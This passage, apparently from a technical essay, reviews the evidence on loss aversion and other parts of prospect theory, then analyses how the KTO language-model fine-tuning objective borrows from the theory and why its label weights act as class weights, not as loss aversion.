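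Five further studies with 2,001 people used shuffled rows and balanced the losses around the gain. For example, a gain of $6 came with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. Most versions also replaced "accept" and "reject" with a choice between the bet and getting zero. The table shows the share of people who took a bet with an equal gain and loss, and the average λ from each list. The last column shows the average λ that random but consistent answers would produce on the same list.

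| Amount won or lost | Share taking the bet | Average λ | Average λ from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6, imaginary money | 50.7% and 52.0% | 0.92 and 0.91 | 0.88 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| $10 | 63.8% | not estimated | not applicable |
| $20 | 49.8% | not estimated | not applicable |
| $40 | 34.5% | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| $100 | 27% and 33.5% | 1.45 and 1.64 | 1.37 and 1.25 |

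Zeif and Yechiam conclude that loss aversion is absent up to about 20 dollars, weak at 40 dollars (λ = 1.16) and clear at 100 dollars, where λ averaged 1.54 across the two studies.

The last column of the table is a reason to be careful with these coefficients. Spacing the losses evenly around the gain in dollars does not space λ evenly around 1, because λ is a ratio. With a gain of 100 dollars, a loss of 25 gives a λ of 4, while a loss of 175, equally far from the gain, gives 0.57. The lists for larger stakes also covered a wider range of losses in proportion to the gain, so random answers alone would make λ seem to rise between 6 and 100 dollars.

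The share of people who take the equal bets avoids this problem and shows the same trend. The most useful comparison comes from a study in which 400 people each considered equal bets of 10, 20 and 40 dollars. As the stakes rose, the share willing to play fell from 63.8 to 49.8 to 34.5 percent. If λ were constant and above 1, most people would refuse all three bets.

The bets appeared in random order, so some participants saw an equal bet first, before the rest of the list could influence them. Even in the first study, which had an unbalanced list, 53 percent of those who started with the 6-dollar bet took it, compared with 22.8 percent of the whole sample. The other bets on the list therefore seem to explain much of that lower rate.

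The real-money result is less persuasive than it looks. Participants began with 8 dollars from the experimenters and could lose no more than that. Someone who thinks of the 8 dollars as a windfall may see a loss of 6 dollars as a smaller gain, in which case λ would not apply. Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge that losing one's own money might feel different. Their participants were also experienced at online studies, and these studies did not test the balanced lists on a representative sample of households like the one in the American surveys.

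In a final study, the same people who were evenly split over the 6-dollar bet asked 73 percent more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay for it. People who demanded a larger premium were slightly more likely to avoid bets, with a correlation of 0.17. Mrkva and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.55 between the coin-toss measure and a similar premium for a model car, and had taken it as a sign that loss aversion underlies both. The much weaker correlation with shuffled bets suggests that the similar format of their two tasks produced part of the earlier correlation.

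### Does the range of amounts change people's preferences?

Other research treats the influence of the list as a clue to how people value money. According to the theory of decision by sampling, people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen recently. If the other gains are 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50 dollars, a gain of 12 dollars is larger than two of the five, so its value is 2/5. People judge losses against other losses in the same way.

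Walasek and Stewart (2014) tested this in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* by varying the largest gain and loss that people saw. When gains went up to 40 dollars and losses only to 20, a loss of 10 dollars and a gain of 20 dollars each ranked about halfway up their range. The theory therefore predicts a λ of about 2 in this case, about 0.5 when the ranges are swapped, and about 1 when they match.

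In the first experiment, 358 people each considered 64 even-chance bets. The median λ was 1.79 when the gains had the wider range, 0.88 when the losses had the wider range, and 1.00 or 1.02 when the ranges matched. A repeat with 423 people gave similar results. A laboratory experiment in which participants could win or lose a tenth of the amounts shown also gave similar results, although λ was 1.23 when the ranges matched.

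To estimate λ, Walasek and Stewart fitted an equation to each person's answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = b_0 + b_G \times \text{gain} - b_L \times \text{loss}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b_L}{b_G}$$

Here P is the probability of accepting a bet, b_G and b_L measure how strongly the person responds to each extra dollar of gain or loss, and b_0 is a general tendency to accept or reject. Someone with a λ of 1 can still refuse most fair bets if b_0 is low enough. In principle, including b_0 separates loss aversion from inertia.

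André and De Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that each group's λ came from a different set of bets. When they analyzed only the bets that every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

The choice of bets can change the measured λ even when a person's preferences stay the same. Suppose the value of a gain is its square root, and a loss is as bad as an equal gain is good. The value curve is then steeper for small amounts than for large ones. In the first experiment, the narrow range ran from 6 to 20 dollars and the wide range from 12 to 40. The average slope over the narrow range is about 1.4 times the slope over the wide one. Fitting straight lines would therefore give a λ of roughly 1.4 when the losses have the narrow range, about 0.7 when the gains do, and 1 when the ranges match. This matches the pattern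 in the experiments.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, agreed that the comparison of λ was flawed, but replied that the groups still differed greatly in how often they accepted the bets they shared, in the direction decision by sampling predicts. They also showed that the problem extends beyond their own experiments. Using a large set of choices from another study, they split each person's choices randomly in half and estimated λ from each half. People who ranked as typical in one half could rank among the most or least loss averse in the other. They concluded that estimating λ from accept-or-reject choices is futile, because the method cannot reliably distinguish a heavy weight on losses from a general reluctance to bet.

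In a rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory with Data* (2021), André and De Langhe argued that researchers should fix a flawed experiment, and that the reply offered no new insight into whether loss aversion is stable. They had also pointed out privately that rejections of the shared bets rose with the stakes at the same rate in every group, which suggests the range had not changed how people weighed losses.

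André and De Langhe are right that these experiments do not show loss aversion reversing. But their objection doesn't explain why some groups accepted the same bet more often than other groups did. The range of amounts evidently affects people's willingness to bet, whether or not it affects the weight they give to losses, so how often people refuse a particular bet depends partly on the other bets they are offered.

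### Can small gains outweigh small losses?

Some earlier research even found that small gains matter more than small losses. Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (2007) reported this reversal in three experiments in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*. They think it happens because people want to feel good and can talk themselves out of minding a small loss more easily than a large one. Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, call the support for loss aversion "sketchy" and cite other studies of people's feelings that found no difference between gains and losses.

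Reported feelings can't establish the value of λ, but these studies make the 10-dollar result in Zeif and Yechiam's experiments less surprising. Nearly two thirds of those participants chose to gamble rather than take a certain outcome of zero.

### A multiplier that grows with the stakes

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found much less difference between small and large stakes. They used their longer chain of choices to measure λ for 242 students in Rotterdam. Half of the students considered amounts around 10 euros, and the other half considered amounts 200 times as large. With known odds, the median λ at the reference point was 1.24 for small stakes and 1.35 for large ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Comparing gains and losses of the same size, as in the 1979 definition, gave medians of 1.25 and 1.46. But when they fitted a line to the group's median answers, they found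 a statistically significant increase, from 1.41 to 1.68.

Their students also refused small bets more often than Zeif and Yechiam's participants did. Seventy-six percent preferred zero to an even chance of winning or losing 10 euros, while about 36 percent of Zeif and Yechiam's participants refused the same bet in dollars. The money was imaginary in both studies, and neither presented zero as the status quo. One possible reason for the gap is that the Rotterdam method asks many similar questions in a row without feedback, which Ert and Erev had found can increase loss aversion. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge this and suggest that loss aversion might disappear somewhere between 2.50 and 10 euros.

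Zeif and Yechiam suggest that expected-utility theory could explain why caution grows with the stakes. Rabin's argument is a strong objection, because it applies to 100-dollar bets too. In one of Zeif and Yechiam's studies, 55 percent of participants refused an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 70. Rabin considers a person who refuses a less generous bet, an even chance of winning 125 dollars or losing 100, whenever their lifetime wealth is below 100,000 dollars. He calculates that under expected-utility theory, this person would also have to refuse an even chance of winning 36 billion dollars or losing 600 when their wealth is 90,000 dollars. The diminishing value of wealth can't plausibly explain that much caution over 100 dollars, so something like loss aversion is still needed at that scale.

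Prospect theory could accommodate the trend if gains and losses had different exponents. With an exponent of α for gains and β for losses, the ratio between the value of a loss and that of an equal gain is

$$\frac{-v(-x)}{v(x)} = \lambda x^{\beta - \alpha}$$

For this ratio to rise from 1 at 20 dollars to 1.5 at 100, the exponent for losses, β, would have to exceed the exponent for gains, α, by about 0.25. But Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found almost equal exponents. The medians were 0.84 for gains and 0.82 for losses at small stakes, and 0.80 for gains and 0.84 for losses at large stakes. The ratio would also fall below 1 for amounts under 20 dollars, which would make people loss tolerant about small amounts.

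On balance, the evidence fits loss aversion that grows with the amount at stake better than it fits a single constant. The clearest evidence is Zeif and Yechiam's comparison of 10, 20 and 40 dollars, and even the Rotterdam results weakly support this pattern. It is less certain that loss aversion disappears completely at small stakes. KTO, by contrast, multiplies the value of an answer by a fixed weight for each kind of feedback, however far the answer's implied reward is from the baseline.

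## What do large replications, meta-analyses and population surveys find?

In 2019, a team led by Kai Ruggeri of Columbia University put 17 of the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Most of the original results held up, but none of the 17 choices sets a possible gain against a possible loss, so the replication doesn't provide evidence for or against loss aversion. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, and surveys of the general public provide better evidence. The average λ was about 1.3 in one of the two main meta-analyses of choices involving money and nearly 2 in the other. Survey data suggest that about half of American adults are loss tolerant over small sums.

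### What the replication tested

Ruggeri's team scaled the sums to local household incomes and, like Kahneman and Tversky, used imaginary money. In the combined data, 16 of the 17 results matched the originals. The exception was a choice between a 20 percent chance of winning 4,000 and a 25 percent chance of winning 3,000. In 1979, 65 percent of participants chose the larger prize, while the new participants split almost evenly. When the team analyzed each country separately, 77 percent of the effects were weaker than in 1979, as often happens when researchers repeat small studies with striking results.

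Kahneman and Tversky drew their conclusions from comparisons between pairs of choices, and 12 of the 13 comparisons replicated. One of them is good evidence for reference points. In the first question, participants imagined receiving 1,000 and chose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, they imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Participants leaned toward the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second, whereas people who cared only about final amounts would answer both the same way.

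Another pair of choices supports diminishing sensitivity. Participants chose between a 25 percent chance of winning 6,000 and a gamble that paid either 4,000 or 2,000, each with a 25 percent chance. Both are worth 1,500 on average. Most people preferred the gamble with two smaller prizes, which makes sense if going from 4,000 to 6,000 adds less value than the first 2,000. When the sums were losses, most preferred to risk the single large loss.

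Loss aversion can't affect any of these answers. In one question, participants chose between an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 and a certain loss of 3,000. Under prospect theory, a person prefers the gamble if

$$w(0.8) \times \lambda \times 4{,}000^{\alpha} < \lambda \times 3{,}000^{\alpha}$$

where w(0.8) is the weight the person gives to an 80 percent chance. Because λ multiplies both sides, it cancels out, and someone with a λ of 0.5 chooses in the same way as someone with a λ of 3. One question in the published list looks like an exception, because the word "losing" is missing before a sum of 2,000, but that sum was a loss in the 1979 version.

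The six effects the team set out to replicate do not include loss aversion either. The least reliable of them was the reflection effect, the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses. It appeared in 73 percent of the tests across countries, while the other five appeared in every country.

The team also calculated that prospect theory could account for 91 percent of participants' answers to the pairs, but someone who answered a typical pair by tossing a coin would fit the theory 75 percent of the time. Two questions with two options each allow four patterns of answers. In a typical pair, expected-utility theory permits two of these patterns, and prospect theory permits those two and a third.

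*Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, a press release from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, gave a misleading account of the result. Its title is defensible because most of the evidence for prospect theory did replicate. But the release defines loss aversion as a preference for "small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky outcomes". That is ordinary caution about risk, which can occur when nobody stands to lose anything. The release also describes the reflection effect backwards. Ruggeri's team was more careful in the paper, where they acknowledged that the replication did not answer every criticism of loss aversion and could not show whether a preference for the status quo explains the evidence better.

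### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Brown and colleagues gathered 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles for the final version of their meta-analysis (2024). They found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a much lower average of 1.31 in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018). If value is proportional to money, a person with a λ of 1.955 would risk losing 100 dollars on a coin toss only for a prize of about 196 dollars, compared with 131 dollars for a person with a λ of 1.31.

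The two teams included very different studies. Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated a loss-aversion coefficient. About half of their studies were laboratory experiments, and the rest included field experiments and studies of stock prices, television game shows and, in one case, monkeys. They used the coefficients as reported, although the original researchers had defined λ and drawn the value curve in different ways.

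Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on bets that mixed gains with losses, and only those with available raw data. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data, with equal curvature for gains and losses. This makes their estimates easier to compare, but the estimates come from a small and possibly unusual set of experiments.

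The choice between a mean and a median can greatly change the estimate of λ. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Zeif and Yechiam explain why means run high. If one person weights losses twice as much as gains and another weights gains twice as much as losses, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5. The mean is 1.25, which suggests loss aversion even though the two people's biases are equal and opposite.

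Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight to imprecise estimates, which tend to be the largest, and by fitting a skewed distribution. Its mean is 1.955, and its estimated spread implies a median of about 1.8. Skew in the final average therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two meta-analyses.

The original tasks are another likely cause. If studies use lists of bets on which careless answers look like loss aversion, combining more of these studies makes the average more precise but not more accurate. Refitting the data with a single model does not remove this bias, because the participants still saw the same bets. Walasek and colleagues later concluded that accept-or-reject choices cannot yield a reliable λ, which is also a reason to doubt their own figure of 1.31, to the extent that it rests on such choices.

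Even so, the lower meta-analytic estimate is some evidence for loss aversion on average. Zeif and Yechiam report that its confidence interval starts at 1.1, just above the value of 1 that means losses and gains are weighted equally. They stress that only six of the 19 studies found statistically significant loss aversion, but small studies often miss a modest effect. A third meta-analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt, covered 33 studies of how shoppers choose between brands. Brown and colleagues report that it estimated λ at 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73 in a fuller one.

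### Missing studies

All of these averages could be too high if researchers or journals favored results that showed loss aversion. Brown and colleagues checked for this bias by plotting each estimate against its precision. Without the bias, the imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average. They found many large, imprecise estimates but hardly any small, imprecise ones, and a cluster of very precise estimates sat well below the average.

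Low estimates of λ tend to have small standard errors, which could mean that the true λ is between 0.8 and 1 and journals prefer higher figures. Brown and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue more simply that λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so low estimates would tend to have small standard errors whatever the journals did. The pattern also appeared only among estimates with reported standard errors, and editors have no obvious reason to favor loss aversion only in those papers.

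This is a reasonable defense, but it does not rule out a smaller bias. The 2021 version of the meta-analysis found that unpublished papers gave a λ about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues suggest treating the resulting figure of about 1.7 as a lower bound. That is too confident, because only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished, and studies that were never written up at all could have found a lower λ.

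Walasek and colleagues could not make the same comparison because they used only published studies. However, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues note in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2025) that both meta-analyses found signs of some publication bias.

### A bet that most people should refuse

Chapman and colleagues measured λ in representative surveys of 3,000 American adults, using real payments. In the simplest test, participants could take an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, or take zero dollars for certain. The bet loses $1 on average, so a loss-averse person should refuse it. In the 2020 survey, 60 percent of the 1,000 participants took it, compared with 28 percent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Asked to predict the results, 87 experts, mostly economists, guessed about 30 percent for both groups.

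A single choice cannot separate loss aversion from the curvature of the value function, so participants also answered 10 or 20 questions. A computer used each person's earlier answers to pick the most informative next question. It started from the assumption that λ averaged 2.3, which made the method slightly more likely to classify people as loss averse. The table shows the share of participants with a λ below 1.

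| Measurement | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, main survey | 57% | 32% |
| 10 questions, main survey | 47% | 22% |
| 10 questions, earlier survey | 55% | 16% |

Careless answers can't fully explain these results. If everyone had answered at random, about 50 percent would have taken the losing bet, not 60. Among people who passed an attention check, 53 percent were still loss tolerant. Participants weren't simply fond of gambling either, since only 39 percent preferred an even chance of 15 dollars or nothing to a certain 5.90, although that gamble is worth 7.50 on average.

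The classifications were also fairly stable. About six months after the earlier survey, 71 percent of loss-tolerant people and 67 percent of loss-averse people stayed in the same category. Both rates are well above chance, but nearly a third of participants changed category, so a single test is a rough guide to any one person's attitude toward losses.

The real losses have the same weakness as in Zeif and Yechiam's experiment, because participants could lose only points they were given before the bets, worth 10 or 15 dollars. Chapman and colleagues tested whether this mattered by fitting a model that counted every payment as a gain. It predicted 59 percent of the choices in the 20-question series, compared with 74 percent for a model with a reference point of zero. More persuasively, the students received the same kind of starting balance and still mostly refused the losing bet.

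People who did better on a nine-question test of reasoning tended to be more loss averse, with a correlation of 0.20. The lowest-scoring third accepted 60 percent of the mixed bets that lost money on average, while the highest-scoring third accepted 35 percent. But the high scorers also accepted fewer of the favorable bets, 65 percent compared with 74 percent for the low scorers. The high scorers' choices therefore still departed from the average payoff, but in a different way from the low scorers' choices.

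Mrkva and colleagues had found roughly the opposite pattern, with less educated Americans tending to be more loss averse. Careless answers might help explain the conflict. Random answers on Mrkva and colleagues' lists raise the measured λ. In Chapman and colleagues' study, a person who would normally refuse the losing bets looks more loss tolerant after accepting a few at random. If people with less education or lower test scores make more such errors, those errors would push the two studies' results in opposite directions.

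Loss-tolerant people reported more gambling, more recent financial setbacks and fewer financial assets. These correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.15, and Chapman and colleagues could not tell whether loss tolerance leads to setbacks or setbacks make people less sensitive to losses. Most participants also showed an endowment effect, but it was unrelated to their λ. This is further evidence that the classic mug experiments are a poor measure of loss aversion.

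### Can the average be 2 if half of people are below 1?

The economist Colin Camerer worked on both the larger meta-analysis and the American surveys. Their results conflict less than they appear to, because a mean can be high even when many people are loss tolerant. For example, if half of a group had a λ of 0.5 and the other half had a λ of 3.4, the mean would be 1.95. In 11 earlier studies that reported individual results, Chapman and colleagues found that an average of 33 percent of participants were loss tolerant.

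But this explains only part of the difference, because the medians also differ. The median λ averaged 1.83 across the studies in the meta-analysis that reported one, but was below 1 in the 20-question American survey.

Chapman and colleagues think the main reason is that researchers have relied too heavily on students. About half of the studies in the meta-analysis used university populations, and students were much more loss averse than the public in the American surveys. But Brown and colleagues found the reverse across studies, with higher loss aversion coefficients in general-population samples than in student samples.

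Earlier surveys of the public may have missed loss tolerance because of the bets they used. In a 2011 study of the general population, for example, von Gaudecker and colleagues reported a median λ of 2.38 using 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. A loss-tolerant person and a person who weighs gains and losses equally could both accept every favorable bet, so researchers can't tell from these choices how many people would also accept an unfavorable one.

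The finding that half of Americans are loss tolerant may hold only for small sums. Chapman and colleagues' main test involved 10 and 12 dollars, and it offered zero as one of two options rather than as the status quo. Under similar conditions, most of Zeif and Yechiam's participants also accepted a bet to win or lose 10 dollars equally, but very few of the Americans whom Mrkva and colleagues studied accepted such a bet for 100 dollars.

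Most plausibly, published estimates average nearly 2, but this average reflects both people's preferences and the methods and stakes researchers have favored. It is a poor guide to how an ordinary person treats a 10-dollar bet. A developer who wanted KTO's two label weights to match typical users' psychology would find support for a ratio of 2, 1.3 or less than 1, depending on which study seemed most relevant.

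### Gain-seekers and expectations

Differences between people can also hide the effects of a reference point. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,524 people to test whether expectations set the reference point. They estimated that about three quarters were loss averse and one quarter were "gain-seeking", their term for loss tolerant.

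In the first experiment, 500 participants recruited at the University of California, San Diego, decided how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe for money. Some offers paid a fixed rate, such as 20 cents a line, and others paid an uncertain rate with the same average, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. The researchers compared participants' answers to the fixed and uncertain offers to help measure how they weighed possible gains and losses.

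Participants then considered two further offers. Each had a 50 percent chance of paying 20 cents a line, and otherwise paid a fixed amount regardless of how much the participant had done. In one offer, there was a 45 percent chance that the fixed amount would be 20 dollars and a 5 percent chance that it would be nothing. In the other, these two chances were swapped.

Standard economic theory predicts the same amount of work in both cases, because working harder does not change the fixed payment. But if expectations set the reference point, someone who has a good chance of getting 20 dollars will see small earnings from transcription as a loss. A loss-averse person should work more to reduce that loss, while a gain-seeking person should work less.

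People with a higher λ responded more strongly in both this experiment and a second one about exchanging goods. On average, gain-seekers responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, as the theory predicts, but in the other they only responded less strongly than loss-averse people. Campos-Mercade and colleagues would have found little or no support for the theory if they hadn't separated the groups, because the responses partly cancel out. Earlier experiments that assumed everyone was loss averse may have produced conflicting results for the same reason.

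These experiments are good evidence that reference points matter and that loss aversion is not universal. They do not show that expectations are the only reference point that matters. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found departures from their model in both experiments and suggest that the status quo or limited attention could also play a part.

### How steady are the other parts of prospect theory?

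*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) examines diminishing sensitivity using 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It leaves out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had already covered it. Expressed as exponents of the 1992 value function, the averages are about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. An exponent of 1 would mean that every dollar counts equally, so both averages show diminishing sensitivity, and more of it than Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.88. Doubling a gain raises its value by about 59 percent with an exponent of 0.67 and about 84 percent with 0.88.

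The two average exponents are so close that the ratio of a loss's value to that of an equal gain rises by only about 7 percent as the amount increases from 20 to 100 dollars. This is further evidence that different curvature for gains and losses can't explain much of the growing caution in Zeif and Yechiam's experiments.

Imai and colleagues predict a 95 percent chance that a future study using a standard value curve will find diminishing sensitivity for gains. They are less confident about the size of the effect. The estimated curvature depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, which predicted the result better than any other study characteristic Imai and colleagues recorded. Lists of choices tend to produce less curvature than single choices between two options, while menus from which people pick a favorite lottery tend to produce more.

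Prospect theory does not predict this, because in the theory a person's value function does not depend on how researchers measure it. The comparison is between different studies, so another difference between them could be responsible. Still, the result matches what Zeif and Yechiam found for loss aversion when they changed the list of bets directly. A measured exponent or coefficient seems to describe a person in a particular task, so researchers should be cautious about applying it to another.

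The evidence is much better for some parts of prospect theory than for others:

| Claim | Main evidence for it | Main difficulty | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference dependence:** people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point | Ruggeri's team found in all 19 countries that describing the same final amounts as gains or losses changed people's choices. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that changing expectations changed behavior. | Researchers disagree about what sets the reference point, and people may use several. | Strong |
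| **Diminishing sensitivity:** each further dollar matters less | Imai and colleagues found it for both gains and losses across 166 papers. | The amount of curvature varies with the method of measurement. | Strong for the direction, weak for the size |
| **Loss aversion:** a loss outweighs an equal gain | The average λ is 1.955 according to Brown and colleagues and 1.31 according to Walasek and colleagues. Many people refuse favorable bets of around 100 dollars. | Chapman and colleagues found that about half of American adults are loss tolerant over small sums. Estimates vary with the stakes and the list of bets. | Moderate as an average tendency at higher stakes, weak for small sums, and poor as a universal constant |

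## What do the training methods actually take from prospect theory?

KTO keeps the two parts of prospect theory with the stronger evidence, reference points and diminishing sensitivity, but applies them to something very different from money. Its default settings leave out loss aversion, and it doesn't use probability weighting at all. DPO did not start from psychology, but it comes closer to loss aversion than KTO does, as a side effect of its formula.

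### Building the KTO objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues first needed something to put in place of dollars. In the standard training procedure, a number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}$$

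Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, r* is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is β times the implied reward. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. KTO considers one answer at a time, so nothing cancels, and Ethayarajh and colleagues leave the term out. For a model still in training, with probabilities π_θ, the outcome is then the implied reward itself, written r_θ(x, y), which is the natural logarithm of π_θ(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x).

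The next ingredient is the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the prompts and answers they have seen, so they set the reference point at an average reward across prompts. If the omitted term averages out to zero, this becomes the average implied reward of the answers that the trained model would itself write:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x')\big)\big]$$

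KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time because the estimate is poor with fewer.

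The third ingredient is the value curve. KTO replaces the 1992 power curve with the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the change for numerical stability. The power curve's slope grows without limit as an outcome approaches the reference point, whereas the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. Every example starts training exactly at the reference point, because the two copies of the model are still identical.

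Finally, the label weights λ_D and λ_U multiply the value of desirable and undesirable answers. Writing z for the distance from the reference point, r_θ(x, y) − z₀, the value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta z) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-\beta z) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training minimizes the average of λ_y − v(x, y), where λ_y is the weight for the answer's label. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, in which a desirable answer adds λ_D(1 − σ(βz)) to the objective and an undesirable one adds λ_U σ(βz).

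Suppose training has made an answer about 148 times as probable as it was, which is an implied reward of 5, and the reference point is 2. Then z, the difference between them, is 3. With both weights at 1 and β at its usual value of 0.1, σ(0.3) is about 0.574. The answer adds 0.426 to the objective if a user marked it desirable and 0.574 if a user marked it undesirable. Training can reduce the 0.426 by making the answer more probable, and the 0.574 by making it less probable.

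| Part of prospect theory | Counterpart in KTO | Kept, replaced or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in dollars | Implied reward of an answer | Replaced |
| Reference point | Estimated divergence between the two models, z₀ | Kept, with a new definition |
| Diminishing sensitivity, from a power curve | Flat ends of a logistic curve, with β controlling how soon it flattens | Kept, with a new shape |
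| Loss-aversion coefficient λ | Label weights λ_D and λ_U | Replaced |
| Probability weighting | None | Dropped |

Sensitivity diminishes much faster on KTO's logistic curve than in Tversky and Kahneman's value function. With their exponent of 0.88, doubling a gain always raises its value by about 84 percent. On the logistic curve, measured from its midpoint, doubling βz from 5 to 10 raises the value by only about 1.3 percent. Examples far from the reference point therefore have almost no effect on KTO training, whereas a person with the 1992 value function would still care a great deal about a second million dollars.

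How strongly an example changes the model is proportional to the slope of the curve, which is greatest at z = 0 and falls to half its maximum at a z of about 17.6 when β is 0.1. An implied reward of 17.6 means that the answer has become about 45 million times as probable. A long answer can reach this through small changes, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. In an answer of 200 pieces, making each piece about 9 percent more probable is enough.

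### Why default KTO is not loss averse

The logistic curve gives the reference point a value of 0.5, so a fair comparison between gains and losses has to start from there. Let u(z) = σ(βz) − 0.5. When βz is 1, a gain adds 0.231 and an equal loss subtracts 0.231. When βz is 3, both figures are 0.453. The match is exact at every size, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t):

$$-u(-z) = 0.5 - \sigma(-\beta z) = \sigma(\beta z) - 0.5 = u(z)$$

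The curve also has the same slope on both sides of zero, so KTO's default value function is not loss averse under either the 1979 definition or Köbberling and Wakker's. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the function "loss-neutral" when the two label weights are equal, which they identify as the default setting.

Raising λ_U does not make the curve loss averse either. In prospect theory, λ multiplies only outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO's λ_U multiplies the value of every answer marked undesirable, whichever side of the reference point it falls on. If the model has already made a bad answer less probable, λ_U enlarges that success as much as it would enlarge a failure. Similarly, an investor might care twice as much about one stock as about another, but still weigh its rises and falls equally.

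A loss-averse version would be easy to write. Let s equal z for a desirable answer and −z for an undesirable one, so that s is positive whenever the model has moved in the right direction. The value could then be

$$u(s) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta s) - 0.5 & \text{if } s \ge 0 \\ \lambda\,(\sigma(\beta s) - 0.5) & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

With λ = 2.25, this curve has a kink at zero and satisfies both definitions. Training would then push 2.25 times as hard on answers the model was still getting wrong as on answers equally far from zero that it was getting right, but KTO has no such term.

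### The label weights as class weights

A defender of the analogy could instead argue that receiving a bad answer is itself the loss, whatever the answer's implied reward. The original version of the KTO paper supports this reading, since it matches "desirable" and "undesirable" to Kahneman and Tversky's relative gains and losses. The ratio λ_U/λ_D would then serve as the loss-aversion coefficient, and the default settings would put it at 1.

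But developers choose the weights for a reason that has nothing to do with users' feelings. When a dataset contains far more examples of one kind, that kind can dominate training. Engineers often correct for this by giving the rarer kind a larger multiplier, known as a class weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommended choosing the label weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{4}{3}$$

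where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1,000 desirable examples and 10,000 undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D would be between 10 and 13.3. If the numbers were reversed, λ_D would be 1 and λ_U would be between 7.5 and 10. On the psychological reading, the users in the first case have a loss-aversion coefficient of 0.1 or less, and those in the second have one of at least 7.5. Yet the same people could have supplied the feedback in both cases. In one of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90 percent of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate.

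Even when the two kinds of example are equally common, the recommended range leans away from loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that it "suggests a value function that is more gain-sensitive than loss-sensitive", unlike the original one. At the upper end, desirable examples have four thirds of the influence of undesirable ones, which corresponds to a λ of 0.75. They later reported that this 4:3 balance worked best in tests that drew unequal numbers of the two kinds from three datasets, whichever kind was rarer, but that equal influence worked best on a fourth. They also suggested raising λ_U when avoiding bad answers is especially important, which makes sense for a medical chatbot, for example, whether or not people are loss averse.

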